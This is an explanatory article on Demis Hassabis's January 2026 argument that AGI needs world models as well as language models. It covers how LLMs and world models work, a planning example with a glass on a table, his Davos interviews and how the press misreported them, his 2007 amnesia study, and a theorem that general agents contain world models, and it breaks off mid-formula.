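# Demis Hassabis's January 2026 argument that AGI needs world models as well as language models

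## What are language models and world models?

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably need a world model as well as a language model. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. A world model predicts how a situation will change, especially when somebody acts on it. The two overlap because a lot of text describes situations changing, and much of the dispute about Hassabis's argument is over how much they overlap.

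### How a language model works

A large language model (LLM) works on chunks of text called tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. In *From Tokens To Agents*, Barolo (2026) writes that the vocabulary usually has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens and that the training text contains trillions of them, most from the web and the rest from books, code and academic papers. The model's neural network receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

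Suppose a network is given the words "The glass slid off the table and", and the next word in the text is "broke". If the network gave "broke" a probability of 0.2, its error on that token, the negative natural logarithm of the probability, is 1.61. At a probability of 0.5, the error would be 0.69. Training lowers the average error over the whole collection. The correct answer is always the next token in the text, so nobody has to label anything, which is why developers can use so much text.

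One-token predictions are enough to produce whole texts, because the probability of a sequence is a product of such predictions (the upright bar means "given"):

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The program writes by picking a token according to the probabilities, appending it, and running the network again on the longer text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, points out that the network always continues from the real text during training, but in use it continues from its own earlier output, including any mistakes.

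A network at this stage is called a base model, and it continues documents. Given a question, it may well produce four more, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers turn it into an assistant with further training. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it instructions paired with good responses. In preference tuning, people or another model compare responses, and the developers train the network to produce the preferred kind. For mathematics and code, they also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model produces several answers to a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes the three methods as teaching form, taste and judgment.

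"It only predicts the next word" fairly describes how an LLM produces output and how its developers first train it, but not the last kind of training, which rewards a correct answer at the end of a long run of tokens. How much this later training adds is less clear. Van Duijn and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the model's knowledge comes mostly from the first stage, with later training only teaching the model to draw on it.

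A text-only model can read that a glass stands near the edge of a table. A multimodal model, such as Google's Gemini, can also take in a photograph of the glass or a video of somebody knocking it. Software cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, much as it does with tokens of text, and the network processes both together. Video carries information that captions tend to leave out, such as how far a glass slides when bumped. A large network trained on broad data for many uses is called a foundation model, whatever media it handles. Van Duijn and colleagues use "LLM" for both text-only and multimodal systems, so an argument that "LLMs" lack something can be true of text-only models but false of multimodal ones.

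### What a world model predicts

In its strict sense a world model is a learned estimate of

P(next state | current state, action)

The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For a glass on a table, that includes its position, its speed and perhaps how full it is. The action is something an agent could do, such as pushing the glass. The model is an estimate because it is learned from examples, without access to the true probabilities.

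An agent seldom observes the state of its environment directly. A camera, for example, shows one side of a glass and may miss the edge of the table. Many systems therefore compress their observations into a short internal summary, called a latent state, and predict how it will change. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives three properties that separate a world model from other predictors: it takes actions as inputs, its output can serve as its next input, and some decision depends on the result. Feeding the output back in produces a rollout, a sequence of predicted future states.

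The action matters because a network trained only on video learns P(next frame | earlier frames), which leaves the action out. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that such a network averages over whatever actions people took in the footage. If people in the videos lift a glass nine times out of ten, the network will predict that the glass rises. That prediction fits the videos, but it doesn't help a robot that needs to find out what a push would do.

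The idea of a world model goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik's *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arose. Engineers similarly test a bridge on paper because it is cheaper than building several and driving a train over each. Craik described reasoning as translating events into symbols, deriving new symbols from them, and translating those back into events. One of his examples of a model was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers. It looks nothing like the sea, but it adds up oscillations in the way the tide does, which was enough for Craik to call it a model.

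The idea entered machine learning around 1990. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one loop. Jürgen Schmidhuber gave a control system an extra module, which he called a "world model", to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions.

The name "world model" caught on with *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which describes an agent that learned to drive in a car-racing video game. The agent had three parts. A vision network compressed each frame into 32 numbers. A memory network predicted the next 32 numbers from the current ones, the driver's action and its own running memory. A controller chose how to steer, accelerate and brake; it had 867 parameters, compared with several million in the other two parts. The vision and memory networks learned from 10,000 runs of random driving, and only the controller was trained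 using the game's score.

The controller averaged 632 points over 100 trials and wobbled on sharp corners when it used only the vision network. It averaged 906 when it also received the memory network's internal state, and the game counts as solved at 900. Not all of that gain is due to prediction, since a slightly larger controller without the memory network averaged 788. The full system's scores also varied far less, by about 21 points, compared with 251 for the first controller and 141 for the larger one. The car did no planning in this experiment, because its controller only used a state that already carried information about what was coming. Ha and Schmidhuber also trained a controller for a shooting game entirely inside the memory network's predictions, which they called a dream, and then moved it successfully to the real game.

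### Three things that share the name

Since 2018, the term "world model" has come to cover much more than this. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) counts at least six different research objects now called world models. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Readers need to distinguish only three meanings to follow Hassabis's argument.

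"World model" can mean an internal representation of the world. A network has one if its internal activity encodes, for example, where a glass is and what it is standing on, even if nothing uses that representation to predict what happens next. People who say that a language model "has a world model" often mean this, and researchers test the claim by looking inside the network.

It can also mean a simulator: something that takes a state and an action, returns the next state, and can do so again and again. A simulator need not draw anything. The memory network in the racing game predicted lists of 32 numbers, and Kelvin's machine had only its pulleys. (The tide predictor is a simulator with no actions in it, as nobody can push the tide.)

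Finally, "world model" can mean a generator of video or of scenes that a user can move through. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay from computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, calls these systems renderers and warns that they produce what a viewer would see without guaranteeing that the underlying scene is accurate. For example, a generated city can look flawless from the air but become incoherent when somebody tries to drive through it.

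The categories overlap. DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a scene frame by frame in response to a user's commands. World Labs classes it as a renderer because its output is pixels. The Shanghai team agrees about the output but says its interactive rollouts could also be used to train agents. Both descriptions seem right to me, and they differ less over facts than over whether to classify the system by its output or its uses.

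A system that succeeds as a world model in one sense may not succeed in another. A video generator may draw a beautiful splash but put the glass in the wrong place. A compact simulator may predict the fall correctly without producing an image. A network may encode the position of the glass but have no procedure that uses the encoding to choose an action.

### A planning example

Planning means choosing an action by comparing predicted consequences. Suppose a glass stands 10 cm from the edge of a table and a robot has to clear the space. The robot can either push the glass twice towards the edge or lift it away. Each push moves the glass 4 cm with probability 0.9 and 8 cm with probability 0.1, independently of the other push. Lifting fails and breaks the glass with probability 0.05.

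The world model supplies the possible rollouts for two pushes:

| First push | Second push | Total distance | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 4 cm | 8 cm | 0.81 | stays on the table |
| 4 cm | 8 cm | 12 cm | 0.09 | falls |
| 8 cm | 4 cm | 12 cm | 0.09 | falls |
| 8 cm | 8 cm | 16 cm | 0.01 | falls |

The glass survives only if both pushes are short, so two pushes send it over the edge with probability 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Lifting it carries a risk of only 0.05, so a planner with the goal of keeping the glass intact lifts it.

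That calculation needed the current state (10 cm from the edge), the possible outcomes of each action with their probabilities, a way to chain one outcome into the next, and a goal. Using only the average outcome of each push would have missed the danger, because two average pushes of 4.4 cm move the glass 8.8 cm and leave it on the table. The glass can fall only if a push produces the unlikely long slide. Ha and Schmidhuber had their memory network output a probability distribution because many environments are uncertain in this way.

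The goal is separate from the model. If the same planner is told to break the glass, it will push, using the same table. This is one attraction of world models. Zidan and colleagues note that a learned model can in principle serve new goals, while a learned habit of action is usually tied to the goal it was trained for.

The plan also depends on accurate estimates. If the robot's model put the chance of a long slide at 0.02, the risk of two pushes would come out at about 0.04, and the planner would push. This error is easy to make, because a robot that had practised only 20 pushes would have a 12% chance of never having seen a long slide. Zhu describes a partial remedy, which is to carry out only the first action of a plan, observe the result and plan again. If the first push moves the glass 8 cm, it stands 2 cm from the edge, and replanning will show that any further push would knock it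 off.

Another system might have learned only which action usually comes next, from records of people clearing glasses from tables. If they pushed the glass 80 times out of 100 and lifted it 20 times, the system will assign pushing a probability of 0.8. That number describes what people do, and the system calculates nothing that corresponds to the planner's 0.19, which describes the glass.

The imitator may do perfectly well all the same. If the records include plenty of glasses near edges, and the people in them were careful, it will learn to lift in those cases without ever computing a risk. The difference shows in cases that the records do not cover. On a wet table where every push carries the glass twice as far, two pushes are certain to send it over. A planner can work that out, provided that its model captures what water does to sliding, whereas the imitator has only the habits of people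 at dry tables. (A world model that has never met a wet table will go wrong too.)

It is tempting to put language models down as imitators and leave it there, but next-token prediction covers both kinds of learning. Zhu makes the point with a standard rule of probability:

P(action, outcome | history) = P(action | history) × P(outcome | history, action)

A network learning to predict the words in "She pushed the glass again and it fell" has to learn what people do to get "pushed" right, and what happens when a glass is pushed to get "fell" right. The second prediction is about the effect of an action, which is what a world model predicts, but here it is expressed in words. The training objective is the same for both words, and Zhu cautions that ordinary language training does not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar actions or over long rollouts.

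## What did Hassabis say in January 2026?

Hassabis did not set out his argument in any one place. He gave it in pieces, in a string of interviews over about ten days, and its best-known version comes from headlines about the first of them. He was then leading the development of Google DeepMind's Gemini models. (He gave up the chief executive's job in August 2026 to become the unit's chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).)

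CNBC released that first interview on 15 January, as the opening episode of its podcast The Tech Download. Arjun Kharpal and Steve Kovach had talked to him in London. The following week, Hassabis gave at least seven more interviews at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. Emily Chang interviewed him for Bloomberg. He also appeared on a panel, "The Day After AGI", with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival laboratory Anthropic. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, moderated it. The technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed him in front of an audience. Kantrowitz released the recording as a podcast episode, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2026), on 21 January and published the transcript, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026), on 29 January.

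Kantrowitz's transcript is the best evidence of what Hassabis thought, because it is long and Kantrowitz edited it only lightly. The World Economic Forum transcribed its panel with speech-recognition software and warns that the transcript may contain errors. The least reliable of the three sources is Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). It is an unofficial summary of the Bloomberg interview, so its quotations may not be exact.

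The other Davos conversations touched on the subject only indirectly. Albergotti's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (2026), published by Semafor, reported that Hassabis saw shortages of high-bandwidth memory and a retreat from open research as limits on how fast AI could scale. A company could run out of memory chips even if AGI required only bigger language models. Storyboard18's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis questions OpenAI's early move into chatbot ads* (2026) reported that, when Axios asked him about advertising in chatbots, he was "surprised" that OpenAI had started so soon.

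### The CNBC interview

CNBC wrote in its summary of the Tech Download episode *How DeepMind Plans to Reach AGI Safely* (2026) that current models lacked reasoning, planning and continual learning, which is learning that keeps changing the model itself after its initial training. It added that world models "will likely converge with today's LLMs".

Cát Tiên gave a fuller paraphrase in the Vietnamese press, in *Google CEO DeepMind points out major vulnerabilities of modern AI models*. According to the article, Hassabis thought that multimodal models such as Google's Gemini 3 still worked mainly by recognising and recombining patterns in their data. In his view, they had no grasp of intuitive physics (a working sense of how objects and liquids behave), of causality, or of how one action can lead to different results over time. They also could not test a hypothesis by running a mental simulation,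 as a good scientist does. He wanted a world model that would begin with intuitive physics and go on to biology, economics and the social sciences.

A world model doesn't have to represent physical objects, although discussions of world models tend to be about robots and falling glasses. The state could be the condition of an economy and the action a rise in interest rates, and a planner would still need to predict what happens next.

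Another unofficial summary, Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), adds an engineering requirement. Hassabis regarded video generation as a useful step, since a network trained on millions of hours of video learns some physics, but he wanted models fast enough to run while a robot is deciding what to do. If a robot compares 100 possible movements and simulates each one two seconds ahead, it has to simulate 200 seconds in total before it moves. A generator that runs at the speed of ordinary video, one movement at a time, would take more than three minutes.

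### The "dead end" headlines

The Times of India presented the interview as a "bombshell" for Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. According to the version that the trade site TelecomLive reposted, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis may have just dropped 'bombshell'*, Hassabis told the AI world that ChatGPT's path to superintelligence "might be a dead end" and that making language models bigger and faster "hits a fundamental wall".

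Creati.ai's *DeepMind CEO Challenges OpenAI's Strategy* (2026) repeated the claim about a wall, announced a "strategic pivot" to world models, and dated the podcast to 19 January, four days late. It also quoted Hassabis as saying that language models "don't really know why A leads to B". That sentence does not appear in CNBC's description or in the accounts by Cát Tiên and Stellar Moments. It may be genuine, as it fits the rest of what he seems to have said about causality, but it is not reliable evidence of what he said. The same article claimed, without naming a study, that systems combining language with spatial reasoning beat pure language models by 20–30% on complex reasoning tasks.

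The claim that Hassabis changed direction is the easiest of these to dismiss. The Decoder, a technology news site, had already reported that he was delighted by how well Google's video generator Veo 3 modelled intuitive physics, and DeepMind had released Genie 3, its generator of interactive scenes, in August 2025. He had also made his complaints about current models before. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, quotes an earlier interview in which he listed reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory as missing.

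Kantrowitz opened by asking about fears that AI progress was tailing off. Hassabis replied that people inside Google had never shared them. He said developers could "wring more juice out of the existing architectures and data", and he saw plenty of room for improvement in a model's initial training, in its later training, and in techniques that let it reason before answering. He therefore did not think that language models had stopped improving, which is consistent with doubting that existing methods will be enough to reach AGI.

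Kantrowitz then raised the sceptics' argument that developers had piled tricks on top of language models, and that a model that searches the web still won't remember what it finds. He asked whether this was a limitation of the whole approach. Hassabis thought one or two big breakthroughs might be necessary, but said that either way, large foundation models would be "the key component of the final AGI systems", adding, "Of that, I'm sure." He disagreed with Yann LeCun, a scientist who had left Meta to found a company built around world models, and who, he said, considered foundation models "some kind of dead end". The only debate in his mind was whether foundation models were "a key component or the only component".

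At Davos, Hassabis used "dead end" to describe an opinion he rejected. He rejected it on Bloomberg too, where, according to Stellar Moments, he called LeCun's view of transformers (the neural-network design behind nearly all large language models) "clearly wrong". It seems unlikely that he held the opinion on 15 January and dropped it within a week, since CNBC itself summarised the first interview as a prediction that world models and language models would converge. More probably, reporters heard him say that language models lack something AGI needs and wrote that language models will not lead to AGI. What he said still allows language models to be a necessary part of AGI.

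Hassabis's remarks were also hard to present as a fight with OpenAI. According to Cát Tiên, his examples of models that lack a proper understanding of the world included Gemini 3, his own company's flagship model.

Fortune came closer to Hassabis's view. In *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, Kahn (2026) began by reporting that two experts, Hassabis and LeCun, had said large language models "are not a path to human-level intelligence". Kahn then wrote that LeCun went "further" and wanted a completely different approach. The article draws on the panel and on a later, Google-sponsored talk, which was almost certainly the Kantrowitz interview, because the quotations match Kantrowitz's transcript almost word for word. Kahn quoted Hassabis on the need for more breakthroughs but left out the certainty he expressed about foundation models a few sentences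 later. Readers would correctly learn that Hassabis thought something was missing, but they would probably not guess that he expected to build AGI around a descendant of Gemini.

### What he meant by a world model

Hassabis had said on DeepMind's podcast that Nano Banana, Google's image generator, was close to AGI, and Kantrowitz asked him how an image generator could be. Hassabis answered by talking about Veo. He said that a model that can generate 10 or 20 seconds of a realistic scene is "sort of a model of the physical world", because generating the behaviour of liquids and objects is one way to show that you understand it. He conceded that the physics was not completely accurate, since it only had to satisfy the human eye. But he saw Veo as a step towards a world model, which he defined as a system that can understand "the mechanics and the causality of the world".

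This definition is looser than the technical one, because it mentions no action or next state and "understand" could mean several things. His examples fill in some of the gaps. A robot with a world model could "imagine many trajectories" from its current situation to complete a task, which is planning with rollouts. In a single answer, he went from generating video to understanding causes to simulating outcomes for a planner. A model that can do the first may not be able to do the other two, so Veo's realism supports his case only to the extent that a network has to learn causes to produce realistic video.

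Hassabis thought a world model would be "essential for AGI" because it would let a system plan in the real world over very long horizons. People plan this way when they spend four years on a degree so that they will have a better job in ten years. He said the systems of January 2026 could plan only over short periods.

Hassabis's example of a degree is odd after his remarks about liquids, because intuitive physics won't help a student predict which qualifications employers will want in ten years. It makes more sense with the broader world model he described in the CNBC interview, which includes economics and the social sciences. But Veo is evidence of progress on physics, while the plans he cares about depend heavily on how people and institutions behave, and much of what is known about that is already in text.

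Hassabis said that DeepMind had made Gemini multimodal from the beginning and planned to "converge that all into one model". He did not say that the world model had to be a separate system. If the plan works, one network will be both the language model and the world model. In that case, "the only component" could also mean a foundation model that had itself learned the missing ability to simulate the world.

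Hassabis had a stake in the argument. He told Kantrowitz that he was spending his own time on world models, along with robotics and smart glasses. In the longer text of the conversation, Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, he praised Anthropic's coding tools and noted that the company made no image models or world models. A theory that AGI requires such models is convenient for Google DeepMind, which makes both. The theory could still be right, and Amodei's was equally convenient for Anthropic.

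### The other missing pieces

World models were one item on a list, and the list changed from one interview to the next:

| Missing capability | CNBC | Bloomberg | Panel | Kantrowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World models | yes | yes | yes, with a condition | yes |
| Continual learning | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scientific invention | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Long-term planning | yes | yes | no | yes |
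| Better reasoning | yes | no | no | yes |
| Better memory | no | no | no | yes |
| Consistency across tasks | no | yes | no | no |

(The CNBC and Bloomberg columns rest on summaries, so a "no" there may only mean that the summary left something out.)

Hassabis explained continual learning most fully. Kantrowitz complained that models had a "goldfish brain" because they could look things up but the underlying model never changed. Hassabis agreed. He described Google's newly released Personal Intelligence feature, which gives Gemini access to a user's own data, as "baby steps". It puts the data in the context window, the material a model can take in at one time, and he wanted the model itself to change as it went along. He said nobody had "cracked" that yet. DeepMind had come closest with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, but games are much tidier than the real world, and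 he did not know whether the same techniques would work there.

Developers had been lengthening context windows so that models could hold more in memory. Hassabis thought efficiency mattered more than length, and that a model should keep the important things and discard the rest, as he said the brain does.

In his Bloomberg interview, Hassabis described AI as having "jagged intelligence", excellent at some things and poor at others. A user can't hand a task over to an assistant that handles 95% of it well, because somebody still needs to watch it. This is partly a point about jobs, but consistency is also part of what he means by "general".

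The likely breakthroughs Hassabis listed for Kantrowitz were continual learning, memory, more efficient context windows, and long-term reasoning and planning. He did not include world models in that list, but several questions later he described them as the way to get long-term planning. On this account, a good world model would solve one of these problems and leave others unsolved. For example, a robot might predict perfectly what happens to a glass near the edge of a table but forget by the next morning that this particular table wobbles.

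Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI would take one or two breakthroughs, and Stellar Moments quotes him telling Bloomberg "maybe a small handful, less than five". Both estimates are smaller than the number of gaps, so he must have expected one breakthrough to close several gaps, or ordinary scaling to close some of them. He didn't say which.

He was also much less sure that breakthroughs were necessary than the coverage implied. He told Kantrowitz that it "remains to be seen" whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough, and that he would side with those who thought it wouldn't "if you were to push me". On Bloomberg he put the chance that transformers alone would be enough at 50/50. He said DeepMind was pursuing both scaling and new architectures "with maximum force".

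### What he counts as AGI, and when he expects it

Kantrowitz told Hassabis that Altman wished everyone could agree that AI had already "whooshed by" AGI. "I'm sure he does wish that, but absolutely not," Hassabis replied. He said AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain". His definition requires all human cognitive capabilities, and he stressed the "all".

Hassabis said AGI must be able to come up with an important conjecture, not just prove one. In physics, it should be capable of a new theory on the scale of Einstein's general relativity. In art, it should be able to start a genre, as Picasso did, whereas existing systems produced pastiche. He also included physical intelligence, citing the elite athletes at Davos as an example. He said systems at the time were "nowhere near" that kind of invention, however many of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems they solved.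 He also told the Economic Times that AGI should generate new theories, according to TelecomLive's *AGI should lead to fresh understanding of how the world works* (2026).

Kantrowitz objected that a system able to do all of this would be superintelligent. Hassabis answered that Einstein and Feynman had come up with new theories using ordinary human brains, and that superintelligence would mean going beyond any human, for example by thinking in 14 dimensions. This answers only part of the objection. Einstein showed that a human brain can produce general relativity, but a single system that could also found a school of painting and play professional tennis would outdo every person who has ever lived, even if each ability were within human reach. Hassabis is measuring machines against what the human brain makes possible, which is a coherent standard but a much higher one than "as capable as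 a person".

The standard chosen for AGI affects the argument about world models. If an AGI must by definition control a body, it needs some way to predict what its movements will do, which supports much of Hassabis's conclusion. Other definitions don't require a body. In his introduction to the panel recording for the World Economic Forum, Benjamin Larsen, one of its AI safety leads, gave the working definition used by the Forum's council on AGI as a system that can perform tasks demanding human-like cognition "in a range of digital settings". Someone who prefers that definition can accept everything Hassabis said about robots without drawing any conclusion about AGI. The argument would then have to rest on his other reasons, long-term planning and the testing of hypotheses.

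On the panel, Minton Beddoes reminded Hassabis that a year earlier he had put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50%, and he said he was "still on the same kind of timeline". Later in the session, and again to Kantrowitz, he said AGI was five to ten years away.

Hassabis's two forecasts, an even chance of AGI by the end of the decade and AGI in five to ten years, don't quite fit together. Five to ten years from January 2026 runs from January 2031 to January 2036, but the decade ends on 31 December 2030. Taken literally, the forecasts give AGI an even chance of arriving before the earliest date in his range. He presumably meant that five years was roughly his median and that the rest of the range covered the slower half of the possibilities. People who heard only "five to ten years" would naturally assume the middle, around mid-2033, and think he was more cautious than he was. He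 was still cautious for Davos, where Amodei, on the same stage, was talking about one to two years or a little longer.

### The condition he added on the panel

Much of the panel was about a different route to AGI, in which AI systems take over the coding and research that produce better AI systems. Hassabis called this the self-improvement loop and said all the laboratories were working on it. He could see it succeeding in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer quickly. The loop is slower in the natural sciences, where somebody has to make the compound or run the experiment, and in robotics, which depends on hardware. In some of these messier areas, he said, "you may need AGI itself" to close the loop.

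Minton Beddoes ended by asking both men what would have changed in a year's time. Amodei named AI systems building AI systems. Hassabis agreed that this was the thing to watch, and said that world models and continual learning would "need to be cracked". If self-improvement didn't "deliver the goods on its own", he continued, "then we'll need these other things to work".

This seems to conflict with what he told Kantrowitz, that a world model would be essential for AGI, since on the panel he suggested that self-improvement might be enough without one. He was probably telling Kantrowitz what a finished AGI would have to be able to do, while on the panel he was describing what human researchers would have to work out for themselves. If AI systems became good enough at AI research, they might invent the world model, or a language model might acquire one through further training. The finished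 system would still have a world model, but people at DeepMind would not need to solve the problem first.

He did not draw that distinction himself. The condition could also be read more strongly, to mean that self-improving language models might reach AGI without anything that deserves to be called a world model. That reading would directly contradict the word "essential".

### The argument in steps

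The steps below reconstruct his argument from these interviews, using the milder reading of his condition. He was far more confident of some steps than of others.

1. **AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including invention and physical skill.** He held this without reservation, as a matter of definition.
2. **Planning over long periods in the real world is one of those capabilities.** He treated this as obvious and offered the example of the degree.
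3. **Planning of that kind requires a world model, one that captures mechanics and causes.** He was confident of this, and used the word "essential", though with an "I think" in front of it.
4. **The systems of January 2026 had no adequate world model.** He was confident here too, but he allowed that video generators had part of one.
5. **Scaling up existing methods will probably not supply everything that is missing.** This was a lean, somewhere between 50/50 and "if you were to push me".
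6. **Large foundation models will be a key component of AGI all the same.** He was certain of it.

**Hassabis concluded that AGI will probably combine a foundation model with a much better world model, perhaps within a single network, and that researchers will probably need new ideas to build it.** His claim that researchers will need to find those ideas themselves depends on step 5 and on the self-improvement loop not producing them first.

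## Why would general intelligence need a world model?

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that a world model would be essential for AGI, and most of his argument depends on this. If a system could be generally intelligent without a world model, it would hardly matter whether language models had one. He gave three reasons in the January interviews: people plan years ahead, robots need to imagine movements before making them, and scientists test ideas in their heads. These reasons differ in strength and in the kind of world model they require.

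### Planning, robots and thought experiments

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that existing systems could plan over only one timescale. In his example, a student who takes a degree to get a better job in ten years plans over several. The degree limits which courses the student can choose, the courses determine what to read tonight, and a bad year may make the student reconsider the degree. Nobody could plan this way by predicting ten years second by second. The model has to take large steps, such as passing the second year, and Zhu notes that world models can represent the world at whatever level of abstraction a decision needs.

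The example is weaker than it looks because many students never compare ten-year futures. They go to university because their parents and friends expect it, and this usually works out, since earlier generations have learned where a degree leads. A system that copied these students would do about as well until the value of a degree changed.

Robots are a clearer case, because trial and error is slow in the physical world and some errors are permanent. A robot that can simulate many trajectories can learn to handle glasses without breaking a series of them. This shows that a world model is very useful to a robot, but not that a robot needs one.

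For over twenty years, Hassabis has wanted a machine that can run the kind of simulation scientists run in their heads. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he described a simulated cell in which biologists could run experiments, perhaps orders of magnitude faster than in a laboratory. They would explore in the simulation and use the laboratory only to check the results.

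In the same conversation, however, he called asking the right question the hardest part of science, and a simulator is less help with that. One test he proposed for AGI was to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Einstein used thought experiments, but a simulator that learned physics from the books of 1910 would have run on Newton's theory of gravity, which Einstein's theory replaced. Running a model forward shows what follows from it, but a scientist who notices that the results look wrong still has to invent a better model.

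### The 2007 study of amnesia

Hassabis studied memory and imagination for his PhD in cognitive neuroscience. His best-known experiment from that period tested whether people with amnesia could still imagine things.

In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) studied five men with damage on both sides of the brain to the hippocampus, which people need to remember events in their own lives. The researchers compared the patients with ten healthy men, two matched to each patient for age, education and verbal IQ.

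Each man heard ten cues. Seven described ordinary settings, such as a pub, a museum or a beach in a tropical bay, and three described events that might happen to him, such as something next Christmas. He was asked to imagine each scene and describe it in as much detail as he could, without using a real memory. A card on the desk reminded him of the cue. The researchers counted the details in each description and combined the counts with the man's own ratings and a scorer's judgement into a richness index from 0 to 60.

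| Measure (mean) | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Overall richness, 0 to 60 | 27.54 | 45.06 |
| References to where things were | 2.38 | 5.28 |
| Spatial coherence of the scene | 0.10 | 3.68 |
| Sense of being there, 1 to 5 | 3.46 | 3.65 |

A difference this large in overall richness would arise by chance about twice in a thousand such experiments (P = 0.002). The patients felt about as present in their imagined scenes as the healthy men did, but they tended to describe them as collections of separate images. They also knew what belongs on a beach. When the researchers gave one patient photographs, sounds and smells, his scores did not improve. Hassabis and colleagues concluded that the hippocampus supplies the spatial setting that holds the pieces of a scene together.

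The study had only five patients, and one of them, P01, imagined scenes normally. The main scorer knew which men were patients, and a second scorer, who did not, checked the descriptions of only two participants. The main result held when the researchers left out the scorer's overall judgements, and again when they left out P01 and his two controls.

Later findings conflict. The review *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* reports severe problems with imagining the future and fictional events in many other patients. But *Sparing of spatial mental imagery in patients with hippocampal lesions* lists three studies in which patients imagined experiences in normal detail, and suggests that those who struggle may have lost more of the memories they would build a scene from. In one of the three, a follow-up titled *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, Maguire, Vargha-Khadem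 and Hassabis (2010) compared P01, who had lost half the volume of both hippocampi, with a similar patient.

*Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014) matters most for Hassabis's point about scientists. The researchers asked patients with the same kind of damage to work out how events might have gone differently. Apart from a subtle difference, the patients did about as well as healthy people. They could take an episode apart, add to it and reorder it. That seems closer to testing a hypothesis than describing a beach does, and it apparently doesn't need the rich imagined scene that the patients in the 2007 study lacked.

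The 2007 experiment found that people can lose the ability to construct a coherent scene and still speak fluently, since all five patients had normal language. Anyone who suspects that language models have the same gap will find this suggestive. But the experiment did not strictly test a world model, because nobody asked the patients what would happen next or what they would do about it. Brain damage can also only reveal which parts a human brain relies on, and a machine might do the same job with different parts, or with no separate part.

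### A theorem about general agents

A mathematical proof could cover every possible system. Conant and Ashby published a famous attempt at one in 1970, titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They proved something much weaker than the title claims, because under their theorem a regulator can count as a model even if it does the same thing in every situation, like a heater that is stuck on.

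Four Google DeepMind researchers proved something closer to Hassabis's claim in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). They showed that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

The environment in the theorem is a simple one. It has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. What happens next depends only on the current state and the action, with probabilities that never change. The agent has at least two actions, and it can get from any state to any other. (A glass that can break fails this last condition, because nobody can unbreak it. The robot in the example below has a plastic one.)

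An agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A simple goal is to reach some state or take some action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be strung together into a sequence, and sequences can be joined by "or". The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent counts as general up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if for every goal up to that depth

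P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

With δ = 0, the agent succeeds as often as any agent could, and with δ = 0.4, it succeeds at least 60% as often. The definition covers only the agent's competence, not how it was trained or what is inside it.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching its first move. Suppose a push sends the plastic glass on a long slide with probability 0.1, and an outsider wants to find this number from the robot's behaviour alone. The outsider gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. One is to press the red button and then push the glass 20 times from a marked spot, getting at most k long slides. The other is to press the blue button and then do the same, getting more than k. The robot can't control the slides and has to press a button before the first push, so the best it can do is press the one that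 goes with the more likely result.

| k | Red: at most k long slides | Blue: more than k | A perfect robot presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | blue |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 | blue |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | red |

The robot switches to red at k = 2, so the outsider estimates the probability as 2/20, or 0.1, which is right. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the outsider the whole transition model without the robot having to report a probability.

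The outsider's estimate is less precise if the robot is less competent. With δ = 0.4, the robot could press red at k = 1, because 0.39 is more than 60% of 0.61. It would still have to press blue at k = 0 and red at k = 2, so the estimate would be either 0.05 or 0.1.

In general, if P is the true probability of an outcome, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

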